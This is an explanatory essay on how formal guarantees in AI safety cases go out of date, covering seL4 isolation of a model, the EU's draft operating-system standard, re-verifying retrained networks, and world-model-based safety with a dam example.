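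Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes what can happen when a safety case is only paperwork. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. A safety case completed the year before had missed the danger of fuel reaching hot-air ducts, which modifications during the aircraft's long life had made worse. Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. He wanted shorter cases that the operators could understand and would write themselves.

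A famous proof can encourage the same assumption. An assessor who reads "seL4 is verified" may not ask which version or configuration of seL4 the proof covers, just as nobody asked enough hard questions about an aircraft with a long record.

### What AI companies do now

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models write safety cases. A safety case assesses one system, unlike a company's safety framework, which sets policy for the whole organization. The company could use the case to decide whether to deploy the system, and a regulator could use it to check compliance. The proposal left open when and how developers should update a case after deployment.

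*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) suggests connecting parts of a safety case to measurements that developers keep taking after release. When a measurement crosses its threshold, this triggers a review of the claims that depend on that measurement. A nightly run of the seL4 proofs would be easy to connect in this way, but the proofs' assumptions would need their own measurements, and some assumptions are hard to measure.

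OpenAI has adopted the idea in part. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves by trial and feedback. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that each new level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. Requiring a safety case before a run can continue is demanding because training keeps changing the model.

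OpenAI described its wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. A model passes through research, internal deployment and external deployment. It must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review covers both the model and its safeguards, so there are at least two fixed points when somebody has to look at the evidence again. A safeguard can also change between reviews, for instance when an administrator updates a driver.

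Other reviews happen on a schedule or when the model changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework requires a formal review at least every 12 months, and updates if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise risk. The framework is a policy rather than a safety case, but these are the clearest triggers OpenAI has published. A yearly review alone would be slow to catch a failed assumption. If an assumption fails at a random time and nobody notices before the next review, the safety case relies on it for six months on average.

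### What the guarantee is about

A formal guarantee in an AI safety case could cover the ordinary software around a model, the model's own behavior, or what happens in the world when people use the model. How long the guarantee stays valid depends heavily on which of these it covers.

| What the proof covers | Change that ends its use | Would rerunning the proof reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|
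| Ordinary software, such as an isolating kernel | new code, settings or hardware, or an assumption that turns out to be false | only for changes in the code and settings that the proof uses |
| The network's outputs for given inputs | any retraining, or use on inputs outside the proved range | yes for retraining, if the checker reads the new weights |
| Effects in the world | the world stops matching its formal model, or people change their view of harm | no, unless somebody updates the model or the definition first |

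Developers can replace an AI model every week without affecting the seL4 kernel proof, because the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are just data in a program's memory. But a new model can still affect the safety case. If the case relies on the old model not being capable enough to exploit a known hardware weakness, someone has to test whether the new model is.

### Isolating a model with seL4 on 64-bit Arm

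In a hypothetical system, a company runs a small model as one program on seL4, alongside a logging program and an update service. The claim "this kernel isolates the program running the model" means that the model's program can't read or change the other programs' data, except through channels the company has granted. seL4's integrity and confidentiality proofs for 64-bit Arm support this claim directly, and the functional correctness proof extends their results to the C code.

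The configuration details below come from the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, and most of the assumptions from seL4's own list.

| Part of the evidence | What the company should record | What ends its validity |
|---|---|---|
| Version | seL4 17.0.0 and the matching version of the proofs | an edit to the kernel, or an upgrade without a new record |
| Configuration | `AARCH64_verified.cmake`, with floating-point support and hypervisor mode | turning on several cores, MCS or debugging features |
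| Board | Jetson TX2, with the Tegra X2 chip | a move to a board for which nobody has checked that the proof applies |
| Compiler | the exact version and settings | a compiler bug that changes what the kernel does |
| Assembly and boot code | who reviewed them, and when | an edit, or the discovery of a bug |
| Processor | that caches, address translation and registers work as the proofs assume | damage, tampering, use outside the rated conditions, or a newly found mismatch |
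| Devices that access memory directly | that there are none, or why each one is safe | a new device, or a change to a driver |
| Access rights | every capability that each program holds | a new capability that opens another channel |
| Timing | that the proof does not cover it | no event, because this protection never existed |

An automatic build can check the first two rows. seL4's build system produces `kernel_all_pp.c`, which contains the source code for the chosen settings and is the basis for verification. The company can compare the file from its own build with the one from the verified configuration. If they differ, the proof may not apply, even if the programmer only changed a setting.

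The compiler needs more attention on 64-bit Arm than on some other processors, because no proof there links the binary to the C code. Heiser (2026) warns that GCC, which the seL4 developers use, probably has bugs and, like CompCert, may interpret C differently from the proofs. According to the seL4 Foundation's notes for version 16.0.0, GCC 14.2 miscompiled `seL4_Yield`, the call a program makes to give up its turn on the processor. That happened on RISC-V, but it shows why a routine compiler upgrade should prompt a review of the safety case.

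The row for access rights also leaves out some unproved work. The theorems establish what programs can do with the capabilities they hold, but an initializing program has to hand out the right ones at startup. The Foundation lists a proof of this step for one 32-bit board but not for 64-bit Arm, so on the Jetson the company has to check in some other way that the running system matches its list.

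### The graphics processor problem

For AI, the row about devices is probably the most important. Most large models run on graphics processors or similar accelerators, which can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without going through the main processor. A faulty or badly controlled DMA device could overwrite the kernel, and no seL4 code would run to stop it.

The proofs therefore assume that such devices are absent or behave correctly. seL4's developers write that drivers for them "can and must be formally verified for the proof to carry over". Many Arm chips have a unit that limits which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations takes it into account.

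The company in the example can run the model on the main processor alone, which keeps the assumption simple but limits the size of the model, or it can use the graphics processor and find separate evidence about the device and its driver. Graphics drivers are large and change often, so that evidence would probably go out of date much sooner than the kernel proof. A safety case that cited only the kernel proof would leave out the part of the system most likely to change.

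Better records can't prevent timing leaks either. Sison (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which x86 and both Arm platforms lacked instructions to clear many of the places where a processor core keeps traces of recent work. Some of the hardware features that keep these traces also could not be turned off, which left timing channels that no kernel could close. If the company needs protection against such leaks, it has to choose different hardware or run the programs on separate machines.

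Some assumptions have no automatic check. No nightly build revealed the register bug that affected verified Arm kernels until July 2026. The company therefore needs to name someone to read the notes for each seL4 release and compare every security fix with the table. The task is small, but a company can easily lose track of it when that person changes jobs.

Isolation is also only one part of a complete safety case. Kry10 has written a safety manual for its seL4-based operating system, described in the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts. Developers following it first build the machine's main function, then a safety function, such as stopping the machine when a person comes too close. They then protect the safety function from hazards such as memory corruption and faulty inputs. seL4 can keep the main program from corrupting the safety program's memory, but even a perfectly isolated safety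 program will make the wrong decision if its sensor sends the wrong distance. Similarly, an isolated AI model can still give dangerous advice through a permitted channel.

### Formal verification in a European standard

Proofs may soon have legal value in Europe as well. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with software, entered into force in December 2024 and will apply fully from December 2027. The EU asked its standards bodies to write 41 harmonized standards for the act. If a product follows one of these standards, authorities presume it meets the act's requirements.

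June Andronick, who heads Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, proposed three additions to EN 304 626, the draft standard for operating systems. They call for formal verification to establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, and the drafters have accepted all three. According to the abstract of her talk for the September 2026 seL4 summit, the standard was still being finalized, but nobody had asked for changes to her additions.

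Before that, the draft did not mention formal verification. The maker of a verified operating system would have received no credit for the proof and would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a source code scan for memory errors. Andronick has a commercial interest in the change, but her complaint seems fair, because a proof of functional correctness already rules out memory errors in the code it covers.

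The additions also make it more important to establish what each proof covers. Otherwise, a vendor could get credit for a multicore build of seL4 by citing the single-core proofs, or pass assessment with a verified version and later ship an unverified feature. A table like the one above, updated with every release, would let an assessor catch both problems.

The organizers of a panel at the same summit described a deadlock in which companies do not invest in verification tools and services without a market, the market does not grow unless authorities require verification, and authorities will not require it while the tools and services are immature. The new measures could help break that deadlock if they remain in the final text.

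### Why retraining ends a proof about a network

A proof about a neural network treats its weights as fixed numbers. Further training changes those weights, and so produces a different mathematical function, even if the code that runs the network stays the same. The original proof remains valid for the old weights but does not cover the retrained network.

A very small network shows how such a proof works. It takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, and its output must never exceed 1:

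*f*(*x*) = max(0, 2*x* − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2*x*).

Each of the two terms is a unit that outputs zero when its sum is negative. Over the whole range, each unit can output anything from 0 to 1. Adding the two maximums gives a limit of 2, which is too high to prove the requirement. A verifier can get a tighter limit by splitting the range at 0.5. The first unit outputs 0 below that point, and the second outputs 0 above it. In each case the other unit outputs at most 1, so the total output never exceeds 1.

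Suppose retraining changes the first 2 to 2.1. The output at *x* = 1 is then 1.1, which violates the requirement. If retraining changes the 2 to 1.9 instead, the requirement still holds, because the first unit never exceeds 0.9. The two changes are equally small, and telling which one is harmless requires checking the new network.

The verifier can still reuse some of its work. With the weight of 1.9, splitting the range at 0.5 still works, so the verifier only has to recalculate the limits on each side. Ugare and colleagues built a tool on this idea in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023). A verifier that splits a problem into cases produces a tree of splits. Their tool keeps the useful part of that tree and starts from it when it checks an updated network. They mainly considered modest updates, such as storing the weights with fewer digits. Reusing the tree makes it faster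 to redo the proof, much as Why3 saves time by remembering which solver worked last. It does not carry the old guarantee over to the new network, and a large update can make the old splits useless.

The main difficulty is the number of cases. If a verifier can't determine in advance whether each of *n* units will be active, it may have to check up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, or 1,048,576 for twenty units. Good verifiers compute bounds that eliminate most combinations, but in the worst case the work still grows very quickly.

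The properties that researchers usually verify are also narrow. For example, they verify that an image classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given image, or that a collision-avoidance network never recommends a left turn in a certain set of situations. The verified networks range from controllers with a few hundred units to image classifiers with millions of weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020.

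For a large language model, choosing a property to verify is at least as hard as dealing with the model's size. "The output stays below 1" is a condition on numbers, but "the model never gives instructions that help someone make a weapon" depends on what text means and what readers could do with it. Before proving the second property, someone would have to define it formally, and people would have to keep revising that definition as they learned what counts as help.

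A proof about a network can also lose its value even if the network is never retrained. If the collision-avoidance proof covers speeds up to 300 meters per second and the operator installs the network in a faster aircraft, the weights and theorem stay the same but the inputs fall outside the proved range. A program can easily detect this by checking each input against the range, and that check belongs in the safety case beside the proof.

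### Guarantees about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach to obtaining guarantees about outcomes. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

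One argument for this approach is that a capable system may meet situations no tester thought of, whereas a proof covers every situation the world model allows. Keeping the parts separate could also make maintenance easier. If developers retrain the system, they can keep the world model and the definition of harm, as long as both are still right, and redo only the proof.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam whose reservoir can hold 100 units of water. According to the world model, at most 8 units flow into the reservoir each hour, and fully open gates release exactly 10 units an hour. The controller opens the gates fully whenever the reservoir holds 80 units or more at the start of an hour. Below 80, the level can rise by at most 8 in an hour, and at 80 or above it falls by at least 2. So the reservoir never holds more than 88 units, and the dam never overflows.

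Years later, silt has narrowed the gates, and they release only 6 units an hour. The theorem is still true, but it describes a dam with clean gates. With an inflow of 8, the water rises by 2 units an hour instead of falling. Starting at 88 units, the reservoir fills in six hours.

The operator could compare the world model's predictions with the observed water level. With the gates open, the model predicts that the level will fall by 2 to 10 units an hour. During a flood, a rise of 2 units in the first hour would show that the model is wrong and leave five hours to act. But in ordinary weather, with an inflow of 3 units an hour, the level falls by 3 units an hour. This is within the predicted range, so the comparison would not reveal that the gates have lost 40% of their capacity.

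A cautious world model is more likely to stay true because it allows for more possibilities, but this also makes ordinary observations less likely to expose a mistake in it. To find one, the operator would have to measure the gates' flow directly before the next flood. Similarly, a safe limit in seL4's timing analysis had to allow for much more than anyone had observed.

The safety specification can become outdated even if every measurement is right. Suppose a town builds houses downstream that a release of 10 units an hour would flood. The specification mentions only the dam overflowing, so the proof remains valid while the controller floods the houses. No sensor on the dam will show that the definition of harm is incomplete. Someone with the authority to change the specification has to learn about the houses and recognize that they matter.

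### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal guarantees about AI safety would be much weaker than their supporters hope. A proof concerns symbols, and their link to the physical world is always approximate. When a model does give useful predictions, he expects them to hold only for short periods. Many of the threats people worry about involve human bodies or whole societies, which nobody has modeled in the required detail. A guarantee about a physical system would also need continual inspections, because someone could alter the equipment after the proof was finished.

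Dalrymple and colleagues largely accept the first point, since their guarantees are explicitly relative to a world model. They answer that the model can describe a range of possibilities, as the dam's model does for the inflow, without predicting exactly what will happen. Engineers already rely on cautious models when they design bridges. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whose proposal for provably safe systems Dickson also criticizes, rely more on hardware that can detect tampering. This hardware could replace some inspections, but it would also depend on assumptions about the physical world.

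People disagree partly because they have different uses in mind. For the dam, an engineer can list the important quantities, measure them, and revise the model once a year or after a flood. The problems Dickson raises then amount to maintenance work that an operator could plan and pay for. His objections are much stronger for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people. The world model would need to cover how advice affects their health, money and relationships. Those effects change with the news, and some depend on how people respond to the assistant itself.

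AI has improved a great deal since Dickson wrote, and may help people build better world models. Agents can already make it much less work to redo a proof after a change. But even with a better proof or model, somebody has to keep collecting current data about the gates, the houses and the people.

The dam's operator is the obvious owner of the world model, because its engineers can measure the gates. But the operator should not define harm alone, since the people downstream bear the risk and the operator saves money by leaving them out. To keep the guarantee current, a regulator could require the operator to consult them on the definition at fixed intervals and whenever the planning office receives an application to build near the river.
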